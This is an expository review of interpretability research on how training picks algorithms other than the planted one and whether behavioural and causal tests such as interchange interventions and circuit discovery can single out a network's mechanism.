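Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection, so that *M* = 0 and the target is exactly ReLU(*x*). Under the usual squared loss, the network then learned only half of the features, as Bhagat and colleagues had found. They also replaced the squared loss with the fourth power of the error, which penalises a few large errors much more than many small ones. In the example with one neuron, the two solutions without mixing both have a loss of 1 under squared loss, but under the fourth power, serving one feature still gives 1 while sharing gives 0.25.

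The repaired network spreads its errors almost evenly across the 100 features. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the features' errors divided by their mean, measures how uneven they are. It is 1 if half of the features have no error and the others all have the same error. The coefficient was 0.999 under squared loss, and between 0.028 and 0.046 when the loss used one of five higher powers, from 2.5 to 8. It varied by at most 0.003 across random seeds.

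The network distinguishes 100 features with 50 neurons by giving each feature a codeword, a set of 5 to 7 neurons that it activates. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords, but any two codewords share few neurons. When a feature is positive, the neurons in its codeword activate and the output weights identify the feature from the combination. When it is negative, those neurons stay inactive, as a ReLU requires.

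To test this, the researchers placed the activation values that one feature produces on the neurons in another feature's codeword. For every pair of features with codewords of the same length, the highest output moved to the feature whose codeword received the values. The network therefore identifies a feature by which neurons fire rather than by their exact values.

The output weights nearly match a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, the matrix that comes closest to undoing them. Given the codewords, three numbers are therefore enough to describe the network: the input weight for neurons in a codeword, the input weight for all other neurons, and the scale of the output weights. The researchers built networks from this description and compared their fourth-power loss with the trained network's.

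| Network | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Trained codewords and three numbers | 1.13 |
| Best hand-designed codewords and three numbers | 1.12 |
| Half of the features exact, constant offset for the rest | about 26 |
| Half of the features exact, the rest ignored | about 28 |
| Random weights | about 56 |

The choice of codewords hardly matters as long as they overlap little. Hand-designed codes not adjusted to reduce overlap had 1.7 to 1.9 times the trained network's loss.

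This is much stronger evidence than the original network's low loss. The target no longer contains a mixing term, the network beats the naive solution by a factor of 28, and networks built from the proposed mechanism perform nearly as well. The result also held when the researchers restored the original random embedding without the residual connection. They found the same codes, and 99.9% of the swaps succeeded.

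The network still computes only approximate ReLUs. When a single feature is active and positive, its output is on average about 0.81 times the correct value. The researchers explain the low output as a compromise, since an active feature leaks into the outputs of features that share its neurons, and scaling everything down reduces the leakage.

The remaining 13% gap in loss is only partly explained. The trained input weights vary within each codeword, and restoring their individual values reduces the gap to 5%. Neurons that belong to more codewords tend to have lower weights, which accounts for about 67% of the variation. But the best-fitting weights vary almost as much in a designed code where all neurons belong to the same number of codewords, so something else must matter too. A network trained with 1,000 features and 500 neurons had a coefficient of variation of 0.06, but the researchers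 didn't check whether it used the same kind of code.

Stefan Heimersheim co-authored the original paper, the refutation and the repair, so evidence from another group is useful. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, trained 400 small networks and measured how much interference remains after reading each feature with the best possible weighted sum. The interference was 19 to 32 times the theoretical minimum under squared loss and within 0.02% of it under fourth-power loss. This confirms that the loss has a large effect, but it doesn't confirm the codes, because they also found that random directions come within 0.05% of the minimum without any training.

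### Which earlier results survive

The measurements of how well APD and SPD reproduced the trained network are still valid. They compared each decomposition with the network's own weights and outputs, so they don't depend on why the network had a low loss.

The finding of 100 pieces in the input weights also holds, but it is weaker evidence than it seemed. Because the 100 feature directions are linearly independent, one can write the effect of any input weights on the data, even random ones, as a sum of 100 rank-one pieces that each respond to a single feature. The naive solution would need only 50 pieces because it ignores half of the features. Finding 100 therefore shows that every feature affects the neurons, but not whether the network computes in superposition or exploits mixing.

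The original paper described each APD component as computing *x*ᵢ + ReLU(*x*ᵢ) for one feature. That description is inaccurate, because the MLP's training target also included small corrections to the other 99 outputs. We can't use the output weights to decide between APD and SPD, because nobody knows the network's full mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues thought SPD's results fitted a theory of computation in superposition better than APD's did, but this no longer favours SPD, since the network probably doesn't compute in superposition.

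Two related testbeds, which spread the neurons over two or three MLP layers, probably have the same problem. They use the same task with a random embedding and a residual connection, so the combined target of their MLP layers is again ReLU(*x*) + *Mx*. Bhagat and colleagues tested only the single-layer network, so it isn't known how much of the deeper networks' performance depends on mixing.

Results on features that are merely stored in superposition are unaffected. APD and SPD had also decomposed simpler networks that compress 5 features into 2 dimensions, or 40 into 10, and then reconstruct them. The expected mechanisms in these networks are the columns of a weight matrix, and both methods recovered the columns' directions almost perfectly. APD made the columns 6% to 11% too small on average, while SPD's average error in size was about 1%. Goodfire, the company where SPD's developers work,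 says such methods can identify known mechanisms in toy models that operate on representations in superposition. These results support that claim, but the compressed computation model doesn't show that the methods can also separate computations in superposition.

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) used the original network again in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, to test a faster method that decomposes only the mechanisms for chosen inputs. They chose three features, and the method found exactly three pieces in the input weights in about 500 training steps, compared with about 2,500 for a full decomposition. The result agreed with the full decomposition. Vigouroux and Sharkey call this recovering the ground truth, but that is justified only for which features the input weights read, not for what the network computes.

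Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to test APD and SPD on the repaired network. For the input weights, the natural reference answer is one codeword per feature. The output weights are harder to split. They could count as one large component, as in SPD's result, because they closely resemble a single linear map that undoes the encoding. They could also count as 100 components, as in APD's result, because each output reads mainly from the neurons in its own codeword. Unless the researchers choose between these two answers before running the methods, they could again use a method's output to decide what the right answer was.

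## Why does training favour a solution the designer did not intend?

An ordinary loss depends only on a network's answers, so the planted algorithm and any other that answers equally well get the same loss. Which one the network learns then depends on the architecture, the choice of training examples, any extra terms in the loss, the optimiser (the rule for turning the loss into changes to the weights) and chance.

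### Architecture: too few layers for the intended steps

Many tasks have an obvious step-by-step program that stores a state and updates it after each input. In parity, one of the simplest of these tasks, the inputs are bits, and the state is 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 if it is even. Each 1 therefore flips the state, and each 0 leaves it unchanged. A designer who labels sequences with this program might expect the network to store one bit and flip it whenever the input is 1.

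A typical transformer can't do this for a long sequence in a single pass. Each update needs the result of the one before, so 100 updates would take about 100 layers. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved that much shallower solutions exist for every task with a finite number of states. They call a solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the sequence. For parity, one layer is enough:

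1. Attention weights all the positions so far equally, which gives a value proportional to the number of 1s.
2. The MLP layer converts this count to 1 if it is odd and 0 if it is even.

| Input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State, flipped step by step | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Number of 1s so far | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Count converted to odd or even | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

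The two methods give the same states, but only the shortcut uses a count. Relying on a count is also a weakness, because a ReLU layer can't continue an alternating pattern indefinitely. The layer has to store whether each count is odd or even, and it can go wrong on counts that were rare or absent in training.

Liu and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of 40 bits, about half of them 1s, and then tested them on sequences with other proportions of 1s. Accuracy fell sharply as the proportion moved away from a half, and also fell on longer sequences. A recurrent network, which updates a state after every input, stayed at 100% in both tests. The errors suggest that the transformers were counting, but the researchers don't claim that the trained networks match the solutions in their proofs.

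Counting isn't enough when the order of the updates matters, as it does with permutations. But a network can combine neighbouring updates in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. Each layer doubles the number of updates covered, so seven layers are enough for 100.

Training doesn't reliably produce these shortcuts. Liu and colleagues trained networks with 1 to 16 layers on 19 tasks, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every task, there was a depth at which the best of 20 runs got more than 99% of the states right. But with two layers, the best run on parity scored 99.8% while the median run scored 83.0%. Since a two-layer network can represent a nearly perfect solution, a lack of capacity doesn't explain the median score.

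### Two algorithms from the same setup

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) found that networks can also learn either of two successful algorithms. They trained language models on sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects. After each permutation, the model had to give the resulting arrangement.

Some models learned what the researchers call the associative algorithm, which combines neighbouring permutations in pairs. Others learned a parity-associative algorithm. These models first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible arrangements. They then found the rest of the answer by combining permutations in growing groups. Both types appeared even among runs that differed only in the order of the training examples.

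The models also differ internally. In one parity-associative model for three objects, an attention head gave significantly more weight to odd permutations than to even ones at 90.1% of the sequence lengths tested. The highest figure for any head in the associative model was 3.3%. About two layers into the parity-associative models, a simple classifier could assign the correct arrangement a probability of about one third. We would expect this if the model had computed only the parity, since three of the six arrangements are odd and three are even.

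Associative models also generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than parity-associative models did. In parity-associative models, predictions of the exact arrangement became inaccurate at shorter lengths than predictions of its parity.

Li and colleagues found no evidence that any model composed the permutations one at a time. They also found no sign that any model used a third shortcut for three objects, which tracks the parity of the swaps and counts rotations modulo 3, even though transformers can represent it because it needs only a fixed number of layers for a sequence of any length.

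### Data: patterns that predict the label

The choice of training examples can keep a network from learning the planted solution even when its architecture can represent it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) showed this with simple logic problems in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*. Each problem lists some facts and rules, and the network must decide whether a statement follows from them. For example, suppose B and C are true, and the rules are "A and B imply D", "B implies E" and "B and C imply F". Then F follows, but D doesn't because nothing establishes A.

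The standard method is to apply the rules repeatedly, adding each new conclusion to the facts. The researchers set the weights of BERT, a 12-layer language model, by hand to carry out this method. The first layer reads the problem, and each later layer performs a step of reasoning. This network solved every problem that needed ten steps or fewer.

They then trained the same architecture on problems needing up to six steps, which they generated in two ways. The rules-first method picks random facts and rules and works out which statements follow. The labels-first method decides at random which statements should be true and then picks facts and rules that fit. Either method can produce every problem in the set, but with different probabilities. Each training collection came from 560,000 examples.

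| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules-first | Labels-first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Labels-first | Labels-first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Labels-first | Rules-first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Both | Modified labels-first | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

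The correct method doesn't depend on how a problem was generated, so a network using it would score equally well on every test. Training on both kinds of problem helped, but when the researchers slightly changed the labels-first method so that true statements had more alternative proofs, accuracy on six-step problems fell to 55.2%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to statistical patterns in the problems. One is that problems with more rules are more likely to have the answer "true", because adding a rule can make new statements provable but can never make a provable statement unprovable. Among rules-first problems, the answer was "true" for 49.9% of those with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80.

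To test whether the network used this pattern, the researchers built a balanced rules-first collection, in which the number of rules, up to 80, no longer predicted the answer. On this collection, the original network's accuracy on six-step problems fell from 95.5% to 88.3%. A network trained on the balanced collection scored 68.1% on six-step labels-first problems, compared with 57.3% for the original network.

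This is good evidence that the number of rules mattered, but most of the failure remains unexplained. The original network scored 99.3% on two-step labels-first problems, so it could have learned a few steps of real deduction and relied on patterns for longer problems. That explanation is less plausible for the network trained on labels-first problems, which scored only 53.0% on two-step rules-first problems.

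Removing every such pattern isn't practical. The researchers had to generate ten times as many problems to balance the number of rules alone, and even then they covered only about 90% of the examples. Combined patterns are even stronger. For one combination of the number of facts, the number of rules and the average rule length, 99.1% of the answers were "true". Balancing that combination alone would have taken at least 55.6 times as many problems.

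Missing training examples can also affect which solution a network learns. In Casper's transformer puzzle, half of the pairs were left out of training, and the network probably interpolated between the rest.

### How one repeated example can add a mechanism

The data and an extra term in the loss can also act together to favour an unintended solution. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal Anthropic note on preliminary results, gives an example with a transcoder. A transcoder is a replacement layer that researchers train to imitate part of another model while keeping few of its own neurons active at once. It is supposed to make the original computation easier to follow, but it can do this only if it uses the same mechanism.

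The original layer in the example takes the absolute value of each input separately by adding two neurons, ReLU(*x*) and ReLU(−*x*). With random training inputs, the transcoder learned almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made 5% of the training examples identical, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder gained a neuron that responded specifically to that example and produced the answer in all three places.

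For instance, a neuron could compute ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2) and add the result to the first three outputs. For the repeated example, it correctly gives (1, 1, 1). It replaces three ordinary neurons, so it lowers the penalty for active neurons. But if the first input drops to 0.9, the original layer gives (0.9, 1, 1), while this neuron alone gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The first input now affects the second and third outputs, which should not depend on it.

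Repetition and the penalty are both necessary. Without repetition, memorising the example would reduce the loss only a little, and without the penalty it would not reduce it at all. Olah found that memorisation depended on the product of the two.

He also tested a remedy that penalises the transcoder when small changes in the inputs affect its outputs differently from the original layer's outputs. This removed the memorising neuron, but some other neurons remained slightly wrong. The remedy requires an original layer for comparison, so a designer who has only labels can't use it directly.

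### Loss: why modular addition leads to circles

Most training losses also include a penalty on large weights. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) used such a penalty to explain why networks that learn modular addition represent numbers as waves.

The analysed network has one hidden layer, which squares its inputs instead of using ReLU. For the numbers *a* and *b*, a neuron computes (*u*(*a*) + *v*(*b*))² and adds *w*(*c*) times the result to the logit of each answer *c*. The lists of weights *u*, *v* and *w* each have one entry per number.

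This network doesn't need waves to get every answer right. It can memorise the whole addition table with two neurons for each pair. Let *A* be 1 if the first input is the first number in that pair and 0 otherwise, and let *B* be the same for the second. Together the two neurons compute

¼(*A* + *B*)² − ¼(*A* − *B*)² = *AB*,

which is 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. They add this value to the logit of the correct answer. The same construction would work for any table of answers, even a random one.

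The two solutions differ in their margins. A solution's margin is the smallest gap, over all inputs, between the logit of the right answer and the highest logit of any wrong answer. Making all the weights larger increases the margin and lowers the ordinary loss, but it also increases the weight penalty. When this penalty is very small, the network with the largest margin for a given size of weights has the lowest total loss.

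Morwani and colleagues fixed the size of the weights at 1, measured as the cube root of the sum of each neuron's cubed length. They proved that, for a prime modulus *p* and a network with at least 4(*p* − 1) neurons, the largest possible margin is √(2/27) / (√*p* (*p* − 1)). In any network that reaches this margin, each neuron's three lists of weights are cosine waves that share one frequency.

For *p* = 71, this margin is about 0.00046. The memorising network's margin is at most 2 / (3√3 *p*²), or about 0.00008, even with the best scaling of its weights. The waves therefore give about six times the margin for the same size of weights.

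Each neuron uses only one frequency because splitting its weights between frequencies would reduce its average contribution to the margin. That contribution is a sum over frequencies, in which each term is the product of that frequency's strengths in *u*, *v* and *w*. If a neuron splits its weights equally between two frequencies without becoming larger overall, each strength is divided by √2 and each product by 2√2, so the two products add up to only 71% of the original.

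In experiments with *p* = 71, networks that squared their inputs approached the predicted margin, and almost all of their neurons used a single frequency. These results support the prediction about waves. However, the networks had 500 neurons and the memorising solution above needs 10,082, so the experiments don't show that training would avoid this solution in a network large enough to implement it.

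The proof also uses an unusual measure of weight size and assumes that the network trains on every pair. With ReLU and an ordinary weight penalty, the strongest frequency typically made up about 90% of the strength of a neuron's input weights, so the waves were nearly pure. The theorem also requires every frequency from 1 to (*p* − 1)/2, which is 56 frequencies for modulus 113, but the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five.

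The theorem doesn't tell us whether a network will learn the Clock or the Pizza either, because it covers a network without attention heads and both algorithms use waves. Morwani and colleagues proved a similar result for permutations, showing that each neuron's weights come from a single representation. Like the result for modular addition, this explains what the weights look like but not how the network combines them.

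The terms of a loss can have equally large effects in other tasks. In the compressed computation model, an unintended mixing term changed the target, and training on the fourth power of the error instead of its square led to a different solution.

### Optimisers can reach different solutions

The margin result describes the lowest point of a loss, but an optimiser may not reach it, and different optimisers can end at different solutions.

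In a small experiment from *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained networks on three versions of a handwritten-digit task in turn, each with the pixels in a different order. They compared stochastic gradient descent, the basic method, with AdamW, which adjusts the step for each weight separately, and Shampoo, which also accounts for how changes to different weights interact. From the same starting weights, Shampoo produced representations that used fewer dimensions. Networks trained with it also forgot less of the earlier versions, so their average accuracy across the three was higher.

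This shows a difference in representations, not a switch between two known algorithms. It still supports the researchers' argument that architecture and data alone aren't enough to predict what a network will learn. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) makes a similar point about financial forecasting, where models trained with different optimisers learned different functions although their test losses were statistically indistinguishable.

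### What a designer can control

A designer can choose the architecture, data, loss and optimiser, but it is harder to predict how these choices will affect the mechanism the network learns. The designer has the most control when the architecture makes an algorithm impossible. For example, fixing the attention weights stops attention from multiplying two numbers, which the Clock requires, but doesn't determine which alternative the network uses. Other settings only make an algorithm more or less likely, as the attention rate and width did for the Clock and the Pizza.

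Li and colleagues tested how much architecture and starting weights affected which of the two algorithms a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between them. Pythia language models tended to learn the associative algorithm when they had already been trained on ordinary text, and the parity-associative one when they started from random weights. Model size made little difference. For these comparisons, they classified the models early in training by how accuracy changed with sequence length, and did not repeat all of the internal tests.

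They could also steer the outcome with a preliminary task:

- Training a model to predict parity first led to the parity-associative algorithm, even in pretrained Pythia models that otherwise favoured the associative one.
- Training models from random weights to predict the next item in artificial documents, where certain permutations tended to occur together, always led to the associative algorithm. Documents made of random permutations had no such effect.
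- Starting with short sequences and gradually lengthening them had no clear effect, although the researchers had hoped it would encourage the associative algorithm. Two of five models learned it and three learned the other.

Liu and colleagues recovered the step-by-step solution for parity by changing both the data and the architecture. They gave the transformer the earlier states as part of its input, so that it had to make only one update at a time, and biased its attention towards recent positions. The network then kept 100% accuracy when the proportion of 1s changed and when the sequences became longer. Supplying the states without the attention bias didn't improve accuracy on longer sequences, probably because the network could still use the shortcut instead. The repaired network could no longer process the whole sequence at once, which is the shortcut's main advantage.

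Chance is the hardest cause for a designer to use deliberately, because fixing the random seed makes a run repeatable but the designer can't tell from the seed which algorithm the run will produce. The designer can instead train several networks and keep one that learned the planted solution, but this requires a test for that solution.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that research on training should progress from predicting what a network will learn, to correcting training as it happens, to designing training that reliably produces a chosen result. Planting an algorithm through training alone requires the third. Proving that the architecture can represent the algorithm isn't enough. Zhang and colleagues wrote down weights with which BERT solved the logic problems, but training still led to a different solution.

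## Can behavioural and causal tests single out one algorithm?

A designer can check whether a trained network learned the planted algorithm by comparing outputs (a behavioural test) or by intervening on the network's internal values (a causal test). A network can pass either kind of test while using a different algorithm.

### What outputs can settle

If a task has finitely many inputs, running the network on all of them establishes which function it computes on those inputs, but not which algorithm it uses. The XOR networks A and B use different algorithms but give the same outputs on all the task's inputs. Inputs outside the task can distinguish A from B, but other pairs of networks give the same output on every possible input. For example, network B outputs ReLU(*a* − *b*) + ReLU(*b* − *a*). A network with one neuron and direct connections from the inputs could output 2ReLU(*a* − *b*)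 − *a* + *b*, which has the same value for all real *a* and *b*.

A proof about outputs can't single out one algorithm either. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied transcoders and similar replacement layers for language models. They proved upper bounds on how far the replacement's output can differ from the original's anywhere in a continuous region around the model's internal values for a sentence. These bounds cover infinitely many cases, but even a bound of zero would show only that the outputs match.

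He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, built two networks of noisy units, one in which the units feed back into each other and one in which the signal passes along a single chain. Two time steps after any input, both networks have exactly the same output probabilities, so reading only the output at that point cannot tell them apart, however many trials are run. Recording one interior unit as well tells them apart at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

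### Counting the explanations of an XOR network

Méloux and colleagues tested whether the usual criteria leave only one explanation, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output, and they trained it on XOR. They searched in two directions:

- Starting from circuits, they ran every sub-network on its own and kept those that got every answer right. They then looked for every way to interpret each neuron as a logic gate that fitted its activations.
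- Starting from algorithms, they took a formula for XOR and looked for neurons that gave it an IIA of 1.

The first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 interpretations in total. The second search covered only two formulas. Both matched perfectly, and together they could be placed in the network in 159 ways.

A second XOR network of the same size shows how one circuit can have so many interpretations. In one of its first-layer neurons, the activations for (0, 1) and (1, 0) lie between those for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the neuron fits two different logic gates, depending on where the threshold is set. A threshold between the activation for (0, 0) and the middle ones makes it a NOR gate, which detects (0, 0). A threshold between the middle ones and the activation for (1, 1) makes it a NAND gate, which detects everything except (1, 1).

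The researchers list 24 interpretations for one circuit in this network, but some of these differ very little. In two of them, the first layer computes NAND and NOR, and a later neuron either takes the OR of the two or copies the first. OR and copying give different results only if NAND is 0 and NOR is 1, which no input produces. If we treat gates as the same when they agree on every combination that occurs, the 24 interpretations reduce to six, so the raw counts exaggerate the problem, but more than one interpretation still remains.

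Swapping activations between inputs is a stricter test because it can create combinations of activations that no input produces. The second network had 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations, but only 4 of the 56 XOR formulas reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement of an algorithm. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decrease levelled off after four gates.

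The researchers also trained a network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone. Each still works when combined with all the earlier layers, so the full network has at least that many.

A sub-network that gives the right answers on its own isn't necessarily the part the full network relies on, so the circuit counts are mainly evidence that accuracy in isolation is a weak test. The matches between formulas and neurons are more worrying, because they passed the same kind of test that a designer would use to confirm a planted algorithm.

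### How a flexible mapping can match any algorithm

A network may spread one value over many neurons, so swapping neurons one by one can miss it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead learns a reversible map from a layer's activations to new coordinates. It swaps some of these coordinates between the base and the source, then converts the result back into activations.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test becomes empty if the map can be any reversible function. Some map will then give an IIA of 1 for any network and any algorithm for the task, under five assumptions:

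- The possible inputs are countable, as text is.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

If activations identify the input, they contain enough information to calculate any step of any algorithm. The map can put that step's value in one coordinate and record the original input in the others. Swapping the first coordinate then often creates a combination that no input produces. Since no input determines which activations this combination should correspond to, the map can assign it activations that produce the output the algorithm would give. The map can therefore carry out the algorithm itself, regardless of what the network computes.

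Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. In their language task, a sentence mentions two people, one of them gives something away, and the model has to name the other. With a powerful nonlinear map, they reached 100% IIA on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. This goes further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. In a different task, however, IIA stayed near 50% for an algorithm that starts by copying the first input, which the researchers attribute to the map's limited capacity.

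Several restrictions make the test informative again:

- Limit the map to rotations. While a Pythia model with 410 million parameters was learning the task, IIA with a rotation followed the model's accuracy fairly closely, but IIA with the most powerful map was near 100% throughout. A rotation still sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it may also have done some of the work.
- Test the map on new material. When the training and test sentences used different names, IIA on the test sentences was low.
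- Repeat the search on an untrained network. If IIA is just as high there, it isn't evidence of what the trained network learned.

The first restriction assumes that the network stores the relevant values along straight directions. If it doesn't, a rotation can miss an algorithm the network uses. Sutter and colleagues found no general way to choose how flexible a map should be and recommend deciding case by case.

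### A false match with a nearly linear mapping

Even simple maps can produce false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied two-digit addition in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The school method carries a 1 whenever the last digits add up to more than 9. If the model stores this carry, replacing its value in 27 + 64 with the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81.

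The swap can succeed even if the model never uses a stored carry. All it takes is one direction that separates sums with a carry from sums without one, and another that changes the answer when pushed. In a simplified example, let *d* be 1 with a carry and −1 without, and suppose that *d* has no effect on the answer. Let *s* normally be 0, and suppose that raising it above 0.5 adds 10 to the answer while lowering it below −0.5 subtracts 10. A rotated map can swap *d* + *s* and leave *d* − *s* alone, with these results:

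| Base | Source | (*d*, *s*) after the swap | Change in the answer | Change the carry algorithm predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry | No carry | (0, −1) | −10 | −10 |
| No carry | Carry | (0, 1) | +10 | +10 |
| Carry | Carry | (1, 0) | none | none |
| No carry | No carry | (−1, 0) | none | none |

IIA is 100%, although the two directions are unrelated when the model runs normally. The researchers call the combination a parasite feature. They proved that a linear map can always build one if the directions exist and the groups are separated well enough, and that a rotation can too under stricter conditions.

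In Llama, a rotation alone didn't match the carry step, but a rotation followed by a linear change to two coordinates did. Two further checks suggested that the match was false. A map of how the answer changed across those two coordinates showed that the direction that separated the sums was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer. Ablating both coordinates lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needed them, though this isn't conclusive because other parts of a model can sometimes compensate for a missing one.

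They also tested a rule that no competent model should follow, in which the subject's gender decides whether the verb is singular or plural. The same kind of map produced an apparent match for this rule in a Pythia model.

### Equally accurate networks with different circuits

He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to track the parity of a sequence of bits. All 30 reached 100% accuracy.

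To find the circuits, the researchers gave each network three bits, replaced the values of some hidden units with those from another three-bit input, and then gave it three more bits. A swap succeeded if the final answer was right for the second input followed by the last three bits. They tried every set of units on all 512 combinations of bits and recorded the smallest set that succeeded more than 90% of the time. This set contained two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

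These networks may use the same algorithm but store its values in different units. One could store the odd-or-even value in two units, while another could spread it over four. A reference answer that lists particular units would therefore be wrong for many of the networks, even if they all used the planted algorithm.

Training can also change the circuit without affecting accuracy. In one network, the smallest set shrank from four units to three between two checkpoints while accuracy stayed at 100%.

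### How many interventions a claim requires

He and colleagues also worked out how many experiments it takes to establish a claim about a mechanism. Let *α* be the acceptable probability of certifying a false claim. Let *D*\* be the information that an average intervention provides for distinguishing the network from the most similar one for which the claim is false, given the best choice of interventions. Any procedure that is sure to certify a true claim eventually then needs an average of at least

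ln(1/*α*) / *D*\*

interventions. If *α* = 0.05 and *D*\* = 0.01, that is about 300. If *D*\* = 0, the permitted experiments can't distinguish the two networks, and more data won't help.

For circuits, *D*\* shrinks with the square of the distance from the threshold. If the threshold is success on more than 90% of swaps, certifying a set of components that succeeds on 91% takes about four times as many swaps as certifying one that succeeds on 92%.

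The researchers tested this on seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Claims of the form "at most *k* attention heads are enough" needed between 32 and about 45,000 swaps each, and they certified 220 of the 223 claims they tried. Showing that no smaller set is enough is harder, because it requires ruling out every smaller set. Ruling out all single heads took about 1,000 swaps, and ruling out all pairs took 100,000 to 300,000.

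Measuring the success rate on a batch of prompts is less reliable. This method accepted 38% of claims that were false by half a percentage point when it used 100 prompts, and still accepted 16% when it used 2,000.

These certificates show which heads are enough to carry the answer, for a chosen threshold and kind of prompt, but not how those heads calculate it.

### Different circuits that do the same job

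The opposite mistake is to treat two circuits as two mechanisms because they contain different connections. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used ACDC to find circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models saw a sequence of words followed by a repeat of its beginning, and had to predict the next word. The researchers varied only how common the words were. They did three runs per model for each of four frequency bands and a mixed control, which gave 75 circuits.

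ACDC found systematically larger circuits for rarer words, but the circuits were less specialised than they looked. Connections that it found for only one frequency band also helped with the others. The connections that most bands shared were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Repeated runs on one band also gave different circuits, so much of the variation came from the discovery method.

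Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Ablations confirmed that six of these transformers used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference in all six. For word frequency, the tests could still have missed accuracy differences of about one or two percentage points, and they didn't examine individual token positions or features inside a component.

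How researchers score a circuit can also hide such differences. Circuits appeared up to 85 percentage points more accurate when researchers kept every outgoing connection of the selected components instead of only the selected connections.

### Comparing networks without interpreting them

A designer could also check whether a trained network works the same way as one known to use the planted algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* introduces a score for this, called congruity, which doesn't require a description of either algorithm.

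The method makes variants of each network by changing components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. It then checks whether a network's internal activations are more similar to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. Similarity here means that a linear map can convert one set of activations into the other. Congruity is 0 if the network's own variant is always more similar, and 1 if it is more similar only half of the time, in which case the two networks are indistinguishable by this measure.

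To calibrate the congruity score, the researchers wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting the list and two by counting its entries. They made 100 networks for each program, and all 600 were at least 96% accurate. Networks with the same program had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the four sorting programs but 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

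On the task of naming the other person in a sentence, congruity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier studies, which found different circuits in the two families.

The method still depends on some prior knowledge. To make variants of the language models, the researchers had to know which components were outside the circuit, and they got this information from those earlier studies. If it is wrong, the variants may not share the original network's mechanism. High congruity is also only evidence that two networks share an algorithm, so a designer who wants to identify the algorithm needs a comparison network whose mechanism is already known.

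### When several descriptions are one mechanism

Finding several valid explanations is a problem only if they conflict. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that mechanisms exist at several levels, that no single level is the correct one, and that the most useful level depends on the researcher's purpose.

According to Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, a simpler description is compatible with a fuller one if it groups or ignores some of the details and still correctly predicts the effects of the corresponding interventions. In network B, the two neurons have equal values only when *a* = *b*, so it is true both that the neurons subtract in both directions and that the pair tests whether the inputs are equal.

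This also explains some of the multiple answers that Méloux and colleagues found. Two of the four formulas that matched their second XOR network were "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)", which are the same condition in different words. The other two only add a redundant check that at least one input is 1, so all four express one idea. However, the "at least one" step of the first formula matched either of two neurons, so its location remained ambiguous.

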